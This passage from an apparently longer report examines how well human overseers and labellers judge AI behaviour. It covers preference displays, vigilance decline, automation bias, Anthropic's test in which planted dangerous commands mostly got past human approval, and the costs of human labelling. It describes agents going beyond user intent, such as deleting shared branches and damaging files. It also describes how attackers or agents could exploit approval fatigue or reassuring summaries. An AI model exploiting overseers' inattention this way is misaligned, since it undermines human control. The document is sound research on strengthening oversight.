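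A similar difference appeared in the robots trained on the answers. Over 1,000 simulated trips, these were the average closest distances to the person, along with the share of trips that ended in a collision:

| Training | Closest distance | Collisions |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual reality | 1.33 m | 5.8% |
| First-person video | 1.28 m | 4.9% |
| Overhead video | 1.20 m | 5.8% |
| No human preferences | 1.25 m | 5.2% |

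The robot trained on overhead video passed 13 cm closer than the one trained in virtual reality, and slightly closer than one trained without human preferences. The robot that kept the greatest distance did not have the fewest collisions. The results appear to come from one trained robot per display, so some of these differences may be due to chance in training.

Participants felt more confident in their judgements in virtual reality, and about 81% ranked it the most useful display, but confidence doesn't make their judgements right. The better argument for the headset is that it puts people where they would stand if the robot were real, which is where their comfort matters. To confirm this, researchers would need to compare the answers people give in virtual reality with their judgements of a real robot in a real room.

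### Pointing out what people miss

A more realistic view doesn't help if people miss what it shows. In a study done before the *FARPLS* system was designed, 12 people compared 36 pairs of videos on a plain interface and then talked through their screen recordings. One hadn't noticed that a can had lightly hit the table. Several said they didn't know enough about robots to judge some of the details.

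Users of the resulting system could replay collisions and compare moments such as the pick-up. A chart also showed them which feature of each path was furthest from the average, such as its length or the number of collisions. These users repeated 89% of their answers, while those with the plain display repeated 79% (p = 0.005).

People with the new display also rated it more helpful for identifying important features (5.8 out of 7, against 4.1 for the plain display). Yet the two groups were about equally worried that they had overlooked details (3.9 and 4.0) and didn't differ significantly in confidence, so the people with the plain display apparently didn't realise they were less consistent.

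People may have become more consistent because they saw more, but *FARPLS* measured consistency and time, and didn't test whether they had correctly noticed the collisions. People with the new display spent 31 minutes on the task instead of 23, which may have helped by itself. The system's messages about consistency may also have made some of them try harder to remember what they had said.

### Measuring a judgement or replacing it

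A video doesn't show how much power a robot arm uses or how hard it grips. People in the *FARPLS* interviews said they would consider both if the system displayed the figures. Adding them to the screen therefore changes what people base their judgements on, and it isn't obvious whether that is an improvement.

Showing people a collision they missed is arguably better measurement, because they hadn't judged the collision at all. Once they see it, they can apply their own standard to what really happened, and may be annoyed that nobody showed them earlier. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues make a similar argument about their own methods, which they say are meant to change how people turn their values into answers while leaving the values alone. If a reward model assumes that people add up points when they are really judging decisions, it will infer the wrong values from their answers. Getting people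 to answer in the way the model assumes would prevent that.

Their experiments show that it can work. In one, people saw either each path's total points or its regret beside the video, and were not told to use the number. Both groups (39 and 43 people) gave judgements more in line with the number they saw than 42 people who saw neither (p < 0.01). Reward models trained on these two groups' judgements also led to near-optimal play more often in most comparisons. In another experiment, groups of ten learned to calculate one of the two numbers and then judged 50 pairs. Both groups' judgements again shifted in the intended direction.

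The objection is that people can copy a number without judging anything. Someone who always picks the path with the higher displayed score will be perfectly consistent, even without watching the video. The researchers accept that engineers who already have the right score don't need that person, and they present the displayed scores only as a proof of concept.

Training people to calculate the score is more practical, but the same worry applies. Participants who were taught to add up points did so, which made their answers easier for the model to predict. But the reward model trained on those answers led to near-optimal play less often than one trained on untrained people's answers. The researchers attribute this to the difficulty of working out the right rewards from such sums. For example, adding one point to every step doesn't change which of two equally long clips has the higher total,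 but it can make an agent keep driving instead of finishing.

These experiments also can't show that people's values stayed the same, because the researchers supplied the values. Participants learned how many points a coin or a destination was worth and never had to decide what counted as good driving. Real labellers have their own ideas about danger. If engineers train them to count only what happens within a clip, they may stop rejecting the car speeding towards a bend. Their answers would then fit the model better, but a car trained on those answers would be less safe.

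The training may not carry over to a new task. People learned a method in the delivery game and then judged a spaceship game. Those taught to add up points still did so more than untrained people, but the judgements of those taught to calculate regret matched the regret model no better than untrained people's did. The researchers suspect that calculating regret was too tiring and suggest teaching people to estimate it by intuition instead.

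It seems most useful to distinguish showing people a fact from telling them how much it should count. A button that replays a collision mostly shows a fact, while training people to calculate a score means telling them what should count. But even a display of facts has to select some of them. The *FARPLS* chart highlights whatever is most unusual, so it may draw attention to a long, harmless path when a light knock that happens in many recordings is more important.

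Engineers can test whether the display is steering people's choices by sometimes highlighting a feature that shouldn't matter, such as which bin the can went into, and checking whether the choices follow the highlight. They could also show some pairs again a week later on the plain display. A labeller who now notices the can touching the table without a highlight has learned to see something new, and can still decide how much it matters.

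## Fatigue, habit and deference over a long session

A labeller who notices the can touching the table in the tenth video may miss it in the hundredth. But the fifth premise of the argument for relying on people is that their judgement stays reliable over a long session.

Safety judgements can decline over a long session for at least four different reasons, though people tend to call every decline "fatigue". Suppose someone watches a self-driving car on a screen and can stop it at any time.

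| Problem | What happens | What should help |
|---|---|---|
| Tiredness | The overseer misses more of everything, including frequent and obvious dangers | Rest and shorter shifts |
| Loss of vigilance | Danger comes so rarely that the overseer stops looking for it properly | Changes of task, and planted dangers |
| Habitual approval | The overseer presses "continue" without reading the question | Fewer questions, and more informative ones |
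| Deference | The overseer reads the question but accepts the machine's answer | Judging before seeing the machine's answer |

One person can have all four at once, but a break that helps a tired overseer will do little for one who has learned that the answer is always "continue".

### Waiting for something that hardly ever happens

In 1948 Norman Mackworth published the classic experiments on vigilance, which he did for the Royal Air Force because it worried that radar operators were missing submarines. People watched a pointer move round a blank clock face in small steps, one per second, and had to press a key when it jumped twice the usual distance, which happened twelve times in each half-hour. They missed about 16% of the jumps in the first half-hour and about 26% in the second, then got only slightly worse over the rest of the two hours. People who alternated half an hour of watching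 with half an hour of rest did not decline in this way.

Rare targets are also harder to find, even for a rested observer. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people look for tools in cluttered pictures that resembled airport X-rays. People missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16% when one picture in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. People who rarely find anything get used to answering "no" and stop searching sooner.

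Some of these misses happen because people press the wrong key. Fleck and Mitroff reported in 2007 that the effect largely disappeared in a simpler task when people could correct their last answer, because they often noticed the mistake at once. Wolfe's group later found that people still missed many rare targets in harder pictures, even when they could correct themselves. An undo button is therefore useful and easy to add, but it won't help someone who never saw the danger.

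If these rates carried over to driving, an overseer would let through 3.5 dangerous clips in every 100 from an agent that is unsafe in half its clips, and 0.3 from an agent that is unsafe in one clip in 100. The second agent is still much safer, but the overseer catches a smaller share of its mistakes, so engineers can't apply a catch rate measured on a bad agent to a good one.

The labellers in the car-racing study agreed well about danger, but they saw it in most pairs. That agreement may not carry over to people monitoring a car that almost never leaves the road.

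### The judges before lunch

Decision fatigue is the idea that making one choice after another uses up a mental resource, so people fall back on the easiest option. Its most famous evidence comes from *Extraneous Factors in Judicial Decisions* (2011), in which Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso analysed 1,112 Israeli parole rulings by eight judges who took two food breaks a day. The judges granted about 65% of requests at the start of a session and almost none by the end, and the rate returned to about 65% after a break. Refusing parole leaves things as they are, so the refusals looked like tired judges choosing the easiest option.

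The cases didn't come up in random order, though. Weinshall-Margel and Shapard replied in the same year that prisoners without a lawyer, who win less often, tended to come last before a break. Danziger and colleagues answered that the pattern remained after they controlled for this. In 2016 Andreas Glöckner noted that favourable rulings took longer. A judge who sensibly avoids starting a long case just before lunch will hear mostly short ones at the end of the session, and short ones are mostly refusals. Glöckner's simulations reproduced part of the drop in favourable rulings this way, without assuming any fatigue.

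Large tests have found little support for the underlying theory that one effort of self-control weakens the next. In 2016, 23 laboratories tested more than 2,000 people and found an effect close to zero. In 2021, a project with 36 laboratories and about 3,500 people found a tiny effect. These experiments used short tasks, not long runs of decisions. The evidence on real decisions at work is mixed. A 2019 study of telephone nurses in Scotland found that they gave more cautious advice the longer they had gone without a break, but *No Evidence for Decision Fatigue Using Large-Scale Field Data from Healthcare* (2025) found no such effect in a larger set of records.

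People do get tired, and those who compared robot videos for *FARPLS* reported it. But the number of decisions someone has made seems to be a poor predictor of how good the next one will be. The parole dispute shows that when judgements seem to get worse late in a session, it is worth checking whether the late cases were different and whether different people were judging them.

### One dangerous command in each session

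Software agents ask for permission so often that habitual approval has become a practical problem. Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users approve 97% of the agent's permission prompts. Anthropic wanted to know whether users would notice a bad request.

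Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in a test environment. The testers knew that the vendor was evaluating them, but not which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the text of the prompt changed, so approving it did no damage. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Anthropic also gave the same commands to its classifier, an AI model that checks each action and blocks those it considers harmful. In the product's "auto mode", this classifier replaces most of the permission prompts.

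The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%, and the classifier blocked 937, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often only one of them objected, which is enough to work out the full table:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Person blocked** | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| **Person approved** | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| **Total** | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The classifier missed 116 commands, and people caught six of them. If either could stop a command, together they would have stopped 943, or 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the classifier alone.

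People would have caught about 16 of those 116 if their mistakes had been unrelated to the classifier's. They caught six, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance. Perhaps some commands looked harmless to both. A second check helps most when it fails on different cases from the first, but here people tended to miss the same ones as the classifier.

People also did worse later in a session. They blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. The decline looks like fatigue, but people were already approving about 83% of dangerous commands early in a session, before they had much time to get tired.

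The drop from 17% to 5% may also have occurred because the people who reached 50 prompts were less careful from the beginning. Someone who approves everything without reading gets through prompts faster. Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized the dangerous prompt's position or compared people who worked at the same speed.

Anthropic sells the product that came out ahead, and it published the results to explain why it was making auto mode the default. The testers also worked in an artificial environment, where a mistake couldn't delete their own files or get them into trouble with an employer, so they may have taken less care than usual. But they knew someone was evaluating them, which might have made them more careful.

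The experiment also doesn't report a false-alarm rate, and a high block rate means little without one, since a classifier that blocked everything would score 100%. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, about an earlier version, gives a false-alarm rate of 0.4% on 10,000 real actions from the company's staff. That version missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. The post says the classifier is arguably a step backwards for people who check every action carefully.

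Evidence from real use agrees with the experiment. Anthropic looked at sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This evidence is weaker than the experiment's because users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have done different work, and because an AI model graded the harm.

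The experiment is good evidence that people who click through a stream of prompts provide little protection. It doesn't measure how well the same people would do if they saw three prompts a day and had a reason to read them.

### Commands and plans

Claude Code also shows users a plan before some larger pieces of work. Users reject 39% of these plans but only 3% of permission prompts. Anthropic takes this gap as a sign that users scrutinise plans more than prompts.

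The two percentages don't prove this, because most commands are routine and a perfectly attentive user might also reject only 3% of them. Someone may also reject a plan because they prefer a different approach, not because they think it is dangerous. The planted commands are better evidence that people don't read prompts, because an attentive person should have rejected nearly all of them. To test plans the same way, researchers would have to plant a dangerous step in some of them and count how many people object.

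There are still good reasons to expect people to do better with plans. Plans come up less often and use ordinary language, and users are well placed to judge whether a plan matches what they wanted. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compared approval systems and found that the most common prompt, a raw command on a single line, gives the user the least information, while plans and previews of file changes give the most.

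Some permission prompts are nearly impossible to judge, however carefully someone reads them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but allows whatever the script contains. The paper examines 290 reports of agents damaging files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those cases the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt had shown a command without its effects (some reports involved both). The paper attributes the first group to decision fatigue. Given how poorly that theory has held up, a simpler explanation is that people facing hundreds of unhelpful prompts get annoyed and switch them off.

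In Anthropic's data, 62% of users had either turned on the mode that skips permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. A user who clicks once out of impatience can decide thousands of later cases without seeing them.

Software developers interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) also said they became less careful over time, clicked through familiar prompts and sometimes skipped the review when they were in a hurry. The paper warns against treating a long record of approvals as a sign of trust. A system that used such a record to learn what to allow in future would count approvals given out of habit as preferences.

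The obvious remedy is to ask less often. Anthropic says that running the agent in a sandbox, a closed-off area where commands can do little harm, cut prompts by 84%. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues from a model of a tiring reviewer that sending every risky-looking action to a person can be less safe than sending only some. The paper has no data from real reviewers, but Anthropic's catch rates show how this could happen. Suppose an agent attempts two dangerous actions a day. One guard sends the reviewer 500 actions, including both dangerous ones. If the reviewer catches 5% of dangerous actions, they stop 0.1 a day on average. Another guard sends only five actions, including one of the dangerous ones, and lets the other through unseen. If the reviewer now catches 17%, they stop 0.17 a day on average.

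Both results are very poor, so asking people less often can't be enough. They also need to be able to judge what they see, and approving a plan doesn't determine what the agent does later. Anthropic describes a user who asked an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old versions of the code. The agent tried to delete the shared copies, though the user may have meant only the ones on their own computer. Someone who approved that instruction as a plan could easily have missed the difference.

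*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) makes the related point that the information someone needs to judge an action may lie outside the action itself. Reading a customer list and sending an email can both be harmless, unless the email contains the list. A good prompt would therefore describe what the action will do in light of the earlier steps. It would also have to look different from the last fifty prompts, because older research cited in the paper found that people tend to accept familiar-looking consent forms automatically.

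Attackers could also exploit the habit. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the AI search company Perplexity regard approval fatigue as a core vulnerability. It also describes work in which Google DeepMind researchers anticipate attacks meant to wear reviewers down or hide a harmful action behind a reassuring summary.

### When the machine has already answered

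A reassuring summary can also mislead someone who reads it carefully. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation even when other evidence contradicts it. Most experiments on this bias come from medicine, where researchers can compare a doctor's answer with a known diagnosis.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms to rate. Each came with a suggestion that supposedly came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. These are the shares of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly:

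| Experience | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. Tiredness probably doesn't explain this, because the same radiologists did well on the other mammograms in the same sitting.

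The table probably overstates the harm, since it compares results under bad advice with results under good advice. To measure deference, researchers also need to know how often people would have made the same mistake unaided. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* made that comparison with deliberately difficult cases. Physicians who saw a wrong suggestion from the AI gave that diagnosis 56.9% of the time, while those who never saw it gave the same diagnosis 40.4% of the time. The difference was not statistically significant.

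Deferring to a good system is also often right. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians diagnosed images of the ear, saw an AI's diagnosis and then gave a final answer. When the AI disagreed with them, they switched to its answer 79% of the time, and 96% of the answers they switched to were correct. Over 1,300 assessments, they corrected 384 of their own errors and changed 46 correct diagnoses to wrong ones. In 33 of those cases the AI had agreed with the clinician's original answer, so deference can explain at most 13 of the new errors.

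People who get used to a good system may fail to notice when it gets worse. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* tested this with 48 physicians, who worked through four blocks of cases with an AI that became less reliable. Half saw the AI's recommendation first. The other half made their own assessment, then saw the recommendation and could revise it.

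Afterwards, only six of the 48 (12.5%) said without prompting that the system had got worse. When the researchers asked directly whether it had changed, 18 (37.5%) said it had become less reliable, though some of these may have been guessing. The order of judging made little difference. Ten of the 24 who saw the AI's answer first reported a decline, as did eight of the 24 who judged first.

The physicians' average trust in the system did fall, from 3.40 in the first block to 3.03 in the last, and their confidence in their final answers fell from 3.39 to 3.04. Those who judged first also became less confident in their own unaided assessments, although these had not got worse. They may have sensed that something was wrong and blamed themselves, or the long session may have lowered their confidence. Either way, general doubt isn't enough for an overseer to know that the machine should be switched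 off.

People may still defer less to an AI on individual cases if they form their own view first. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia's biomedical informatics department, describes research in which both laypeople and physicians deferred more when they saw the AI's recommendation first. An approval prompt always shows the machine's proposal first. The form in the harder version of the car-racing game does something similar by pre-selecting "no danger". Engineers could avoid this by leaving the field blank.

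Overseers may also have practical reasons to defer to the machine. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) cites American experiments in which lay jurors were more likely to hold physicians liable if the physicians had rejected an AI's recommendation. A doctor who expects this has a reason to defer even when alert and privately doubtful, and neither rest nor a better screen will remove that reason.

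### Does overseeing wear people down?

The decline described so far happens within a session. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that it also builds up over months ("oversight degrades the overseer"), and that the way companies design agents causes it.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that an agent produces plans, commands and explanations faster than anyone can review them, so users fall back on shortcuts, such as assuming that the agent will do what its plan says. They also argue that because the agent does the work, users get less practice at it and gradually lose the skill they need to spot a mistake. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called this an irony of automation in 1983, because the more a machine does, the less prepared its operator is for the rare moment when it fails. Mitchell and colleagues add that if developers treat quick approvals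 as a sign of success and train on them, the agent may learn to produce confident, easily skimmed output, which people scrutinise even less.

This is a position paper with no new experiment. Its evidence includes developers' complaints about tedious reviewing, studies of skill loss in other automated work, and early signs of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with an AI. None of this evidence compares the same overseers' catch rates at the start of a job and a year later. Loss of skill is plausible, but it can't be the main explanation for Anthropic's result, where people missed most of the dangerous commands even early in their first session.

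Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they learned to judge search results. They reply that users only have to evaluate what a search engine returns, but have to authorise an agent's actions as they happen. This makes the task harder, but it doesn't show that people can't adapt, and users who move from reviewing single commands to reviewing plans may already be adapting.

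Their remedies are useful even if the larger argument is wrong. They suggest breaks and rotation to reduce tiredness, and having overseers record their own decision before seeing the agent's to reduce deference. They also propose canaries, which are known errors that the organisation plants in the agent's output to see whether the overseer catches them. Canaries measure attention directly. They also make bad cases less rare, and Wolfe's results suggest that this should itself help. The planted errors have to resemble real ones, or overseers will learn to recognise them. This monitoring is also a form of workplace surveillance, as the paper acknowledges, and people may start working to improve their score.

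The work can also affect a labeller's mood, and through it their judgements, even when they are rested, attentive and uninfluenced by a machine. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) suggest that people who spend long periods on distressing material may come to prefer chatbot replies that offer immediate, unconditional comfort. Similarly, a labeller who has watched car crashes all morning might start to prefer the slower car in every pair.

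Their model of how this would affect the data is simple. If $p_0$ is the usual probability of preferring one answer, $f$ is the share of judgements that people make in the altered state, and $\delta$ is how far that state moves the probability, the recorded average becomes

$$\bar{p} = p_0 + f\delta.$$

Suppose people make a fifth of their judgements in the altered state, and that state makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose the comforting reply. A pair that would have split 50–50 now splits 53–47, and collecting more judgements under the same conditions won't remove the three-point shift.

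Shared conditions also reduce the information that a large workforce provides. If 1,000 labellers work in groups of 200, and the correlation between judgements within a group is 0.1, the usual correction divides their number by $1 + 199 \times 0.1 = 20.9$, so they provide about as much information as 48 independent people.

These numbers are all illustrative, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk say they have no data from people who compare chatbot replies. The evidence of psychological strain comes mainly from content moderators, whose job is to look at violent and abusive material. The most direct of the paper's five predictions is that the preference for comforting replies grows with the amount of distressing material a person has seen. Only companies that hold records of individual labellers can test this. They would have to separate the effect of exposure from changes in the tasks people were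 given, or they could repeat the mistake of the parole study.

### What European law asks of overseers

*Beyond Automation*, a paper on medical responsibility, explains that Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers should be able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output, remain alert to automation bias, and override or stop the system. Article 26 requires organisations using such a system to assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

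These duties don't apply yet. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026), an amending law postponed the high-risk requirements. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety rules, such as medical devices. An ordinary coding assistant would usually fall outside both groups.

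Article 14 is right to address automation bias, but telling people to stay alert to it is unlikely to achieve much by itself. Most of the physicians working with the failing AI didn't notice that it was failing, even when the researchers asked. Authority to stop a system is only useful to someone who can tell when to use it, so an organisation that wants to know whether its oversight works has to test its overseers on planted errors.

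## What human time costs and what it buys

Planted errors, second opinions, replayed clips and rest breaks all take up people's time. The sixth premise of the argument for relying on people is that engineers can get enough answers. Whether they can depends heavily on the job, because comparing short clips takes minutes, while watching a live agent can take months.

### Adding up the minutes

When people answer questions about recorded clips, the time they spend is

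$$T = Q \times n \times s + W,$$

where $Q$ is the number of questions, $n$ the number of answers to each question, $s$ the time per answer and $W$ the time people spend waiting for the computer. In the car-racing study by Kazantzidis and colleagues, one person answered each question once, so $n = 1$. These are the times each method needed to produce its best car:

| Method | Questions | Seconds per answer | Answering | Other time |
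|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReQueST (an older method), quick labels | 3,675 | 1.66 | 102 min | 242 min waiting |
| Quick labels on the person's own drives | 2,205 | 1.66 | 61 min | 5 min driving |
| Plain preferences | 500 | 7.09 | 59 min | 5 min driving |
| Preferences with safety questions | 500 | 7.88 | 66 min | 5 min driving |

A quick label, which describes a single picture, takes less than a quarter as long to give as a preference. But with equal labelling time of more than about 20 minutes, the cars trained on preferences performed considerably better than the car trained on quick labels. Seconds per answer are therefore a poor measure of the total human time needed, unless we also know how many answers the system needs.

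Compared with preferences that allowed ties, the safety questions added about half a second per pair for the first labeller (from 7.36 to 7.88 seconds) and slightly more for the second (from 7.48 to 8.09). Times for individual answers varied by five seconds or more either way, so this small difference could be due to chance.

In the harder game, with potholes and other cars, each answer took 9.07 seconds, only 15% longer than in the easier one. But the labeller had to answer 1,500 questions instead of 500, which took about 227 minutes in total. More questions were needed partly because the learned simulator garbled more of the clips, which the labeller had to skip.

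These figures don't include the time needed to create the simulator. Playing the 600 original episodes by hand would have taken five hours, if each lasted about 30 seconds like the later drives. Training the simulator then took a computer about 10 hours, or 42 for the hardest version of the game. But nobody has to watch the computer train, and engineers can reuse the simulator to ask different questions.

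### Why ReQueST kept people waiting

ReQueST (2020) also has a person judge clips from a learned simulator, but the computer generates the clips. It gradually adjusts a sequence of actions until the resulting clip is expected to be informative, shows it to the person, retrains the reward model on the answers and repeats the process. In the car study, each 50-step clip took 3 minutes and 14 seconds to produce. The best ReQueST car needed 75 clips, which accounts for the 242 minutes.

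Kazantzidis and colleagues removed nearly all of this wait by having the person drive in the simulator for ten short episodes. A person already knows where the grass is and how to get there, so the computer doesn't have to search, and all the clips are ready at once. The clips were also more varied (25.6 against 14.4 on a measure of diversity). With the same kind of label, the resulting car covered more track than the ReQueST car, though the evidence is weak (p = 0.06). Its time on the grass was no different.

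The comparison slightly overstates the time ReQueST needs. Its car had already reached its highest return with 2,205 labels and 145 minutes of waiting, so a fairer total is 206 minutes against 66 for the same number of labels. Waiting also uses up human time only if the person can't do anything else. Engineers could produce a large batch of clips overnight and ask for all the labels in the morning, though they would then update the reward model less often.

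A driver also visits only the situations they think of. ReQueST covered a few kinds that the driver had missed, and the researchers think these were probably rare and low priority. Giving them low priority is reasonable if the aim is to cover more track, but rare situations can matter a lot for safety. The researchers suggest adding one or two rounds of automatic search after the person has driven, which seems a good compromise.

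Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, reported how much human time ReQueST took in a more realistic setting. Their agent had to collect apples in a three-dimensional arena, in one version without falling off the edge. Twenty contractors each explored the arena for eight hours to supply recordings for the simulator. One contractor then spent ten hours judging clips by drawing a curve of how well the agent was doing at each moment. The recordings therefore took 160 of the 170 hours. Even the ten hours of judging may have been more than necessary, since the agent stopped improving noticeably after about 250 of the 700 curves.

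This human time made training much safer. Training with ReQueST caused 3 to 20 times fewer falls than ordinary reinforcement learning, in which the agent fell off the edge more than 900 times even in the best case. The ordinary agent did learn to eat all three apples, while the ReQueST agent averaged two. Every fall during ReQueST's training was a contractor's mistake while exploring, so more careful contractors could have brought the number close to zero.

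The form of the answers also mattered. When Rahtz and colleagues replaced the curves with labels of "good", "unsafe" or "neutral", the agent barely managed to eat one apple. "Good" labels were very rare because the agent ate an apple in only about 10 of the first 500 clips. A curve could show the agent getting closer to an apple even in a clip where it never reached one.

### Watching every frame

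Watching an agent live costs much more, because the overseer has to sit through all the time when nothing happens. Saunders and colleagues worked out the cost in 2017 for their Atari games, where a person blocked catastrophes until a classifier had seen enough examples to take over:

$$C = t_{\text{human}} \times \rho \times N_{\text{cat}}.$$

Here $t_{\text{human}}$ is the time a person needs for one frame, $\rho$ is the number of frames they watch for every catastrophic one, and $N_{\text{cat}}$ is the number of catastrophic examples the classifier needs. In Pong, a catastrophe meant only that the agent's paddle came too close to the bottom of the screen. Each frame took 0.8 seconds, one in 166 was catastrophic, and the classifier needed 120 catastrophic examples. Multiplying these gives 15,936 seconds, or about 4.4 hours, of human time.

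Collecting the 120 examples took so little time because the untrained agent kept attempting the forbidden move. Once the agent had learned to avoid it, only about one frame in 100,000 was catastrophic. If the agent had been that careful from the start, collecting them would have taken 110 days without a break, or well over a year of eight-hour working days. For Montezuma's Revenge, a game in which the player can walk off ledges, the researchers estimated that someone would have to watch for at least a year, because an agent might need 100 million frames just to find all the rooms with ledges.

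These estimates describe the agents of 2017, and an agent that learns from fewer frames would reach those rooms sooner. Saunders and colleagues point out, however, that a faster learner can make oversight more expensive, because it stops making the mistakes that the classifier needs to see. The driver in the car study didn't have this problem, since anyone can steer into the grass on purpose. About three quarters of the answered pairs there contained an unsafe clip, so collecting 120 dangerous pairs would take roughly 20 minutes. (A pair of clips and a frame of Pong aren't equivalent, but the gap is too large for that to explain it.)

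Saunders and colleagues also suggested letting the overseer take a break whenever the agent was far from danger or in a familiar part of the game. The program that calls the overseer back must then never miss a new kind of catastrophe, which is nearly as hard as the original problem. Where the agent can pause safely, the program could instead block every unfamiliar action and leave it for a person to judge later.

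Robot learning has moved only partly in this direction. *UniIntervene++* (2026) finds that in systems where a person can take over from a robot, the operator generally still has to watch, decide when to step in and supply the correction. One exception it cites is ThriftyDAgger, which bases the decision to intervene on how novel and risky the situation is. In *UniIntervene++*, a second learned agent decides when to intervene and what to do, while a person remains as a safety backstop. If that person still has to watch the robot, their hours won't fall by much, and they will spend them waiting for a rare need to step in.

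### What a second answer buys

For clips, the budget is small enough that engineers can consider asking every question more than once. Suppose that each answer is wrong 15% of the time. (This is an invented figure, since nobody knows the true error rate in the car study.) If the errors are independent and there are two possible answers, a majority of three is wrong with probability

$$3 \times 0.15^2 \times 0.85 + 0.15^3 \approx 0.061.$$

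The table gives the time needed to repeat all 500 questions at 7.88 seconds an answer. In the last column, everyone makes the same mistake on 5% of the questions, and the other ten percentage points of error are independent.

| Answers per question | Time | Error if all independent | Error if 5 points are shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66 min | 15% | 15% |
| 3 | 197 min | 6.1% | 7.9% |
| 5 | 328 min | 2.7% | 5.9% |
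| 7 | 460 min | 1.2% | 5.3% |

Each row adds 131 minutes of human time and reduces error by less than the one before. If raters' errors are independent, the first addition reduces the error rate by about nine percentage points, the second by three and a half, and the third by one and a half. If raters share a mistake, the error rate stays at 5% or more however many raters there are. Raters will also agree unanimously on the questions they all get wrong, so engineers who check only the questions where raters disagree will miss these mistakes.

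In the car study, the cheapest way to reduce a shared error would probably be to spend an hour clarifying the instructions, such as whether the kerb counts as road, before paying for any second answers.

Engineers can get the same result as a majority vote of three people in less time by asking two people first and calling in a third only when the two disagree. With a 15% error rate, two people disagree on about a quarter of questions, so each question needs an average of 2.26 answers and the total time falls from 197 minutes to 148.

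They could also use the 197 minutes to ask 1,500 different questions. Similar clips then act as partial repeats, since one careless answer won't much change a reward model trained on forty clips of cars near the kerb. The new clips also cover situations that the first 500 left out. However, this doesn't show how inconsistent the labellers are. Asking a random 50 of the questions twice more would give a rough estimate and take only 13 minutes.

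### Choosing which questions to ask

A question whose answer the reward model can already predict teaches it little. We can measure how little in bits, where one bit is what you learn from seeing the result of a fair coin toss. If the model gives one answer a probability $p$, and the person is always right, their answer is worth on average

$$H(p) = -p \log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits. At 50% that is a full bit, while at 95% it is 0.29. One question on which the model is undecided is then worth more than three that it can nearly answer itself, so choosing questions well could cut the labelling time by more than two thirds. Researchers call this active learning.

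But the model is often undecided about the same cases as people, and people change their answers most on close calls. Suppose that people get the 50–50 question wrong 30% of the time. Each answer then gives only 0.12 bits. If they get the "dull" question right 98% of the time, each answer to that question gives 0.22 bits, nearly twice as much. Repeating the 50–50 question doesn't help much, because cutting the error rate from 30% to 5% takes a majority vote of fifteen independent answers. At 7.88 seconds each, that is about two minutes of labelling for a single pair of clips.

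A model's prediction can be uncertain because its training data included no wet roads, or because the car is 10 cm from the kerb and people disagree about whether that is too close. Asking a person works well for the first kind of uncertainty but poorly for the second. Engineers should therefore look for questions that are hard for the model and easy for a person.

When Rahtz and colleagues used ReQueST, the computer spent the second round looking for clips that the reward model scored very high or very low, rather than clips it was unsure about. If the model gives a top score to an agent that is about to walk off a cliff, the contractor can see the mistake immediately, and the correction is very useful. Whether selecting clips is worth the effort depends on the clips available. Kazantzidis and colleagues drew their pairs at random after initial tests of other methods showed no significant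 advantage, perhaps because the driver had already filled the recordings with interesting moments.

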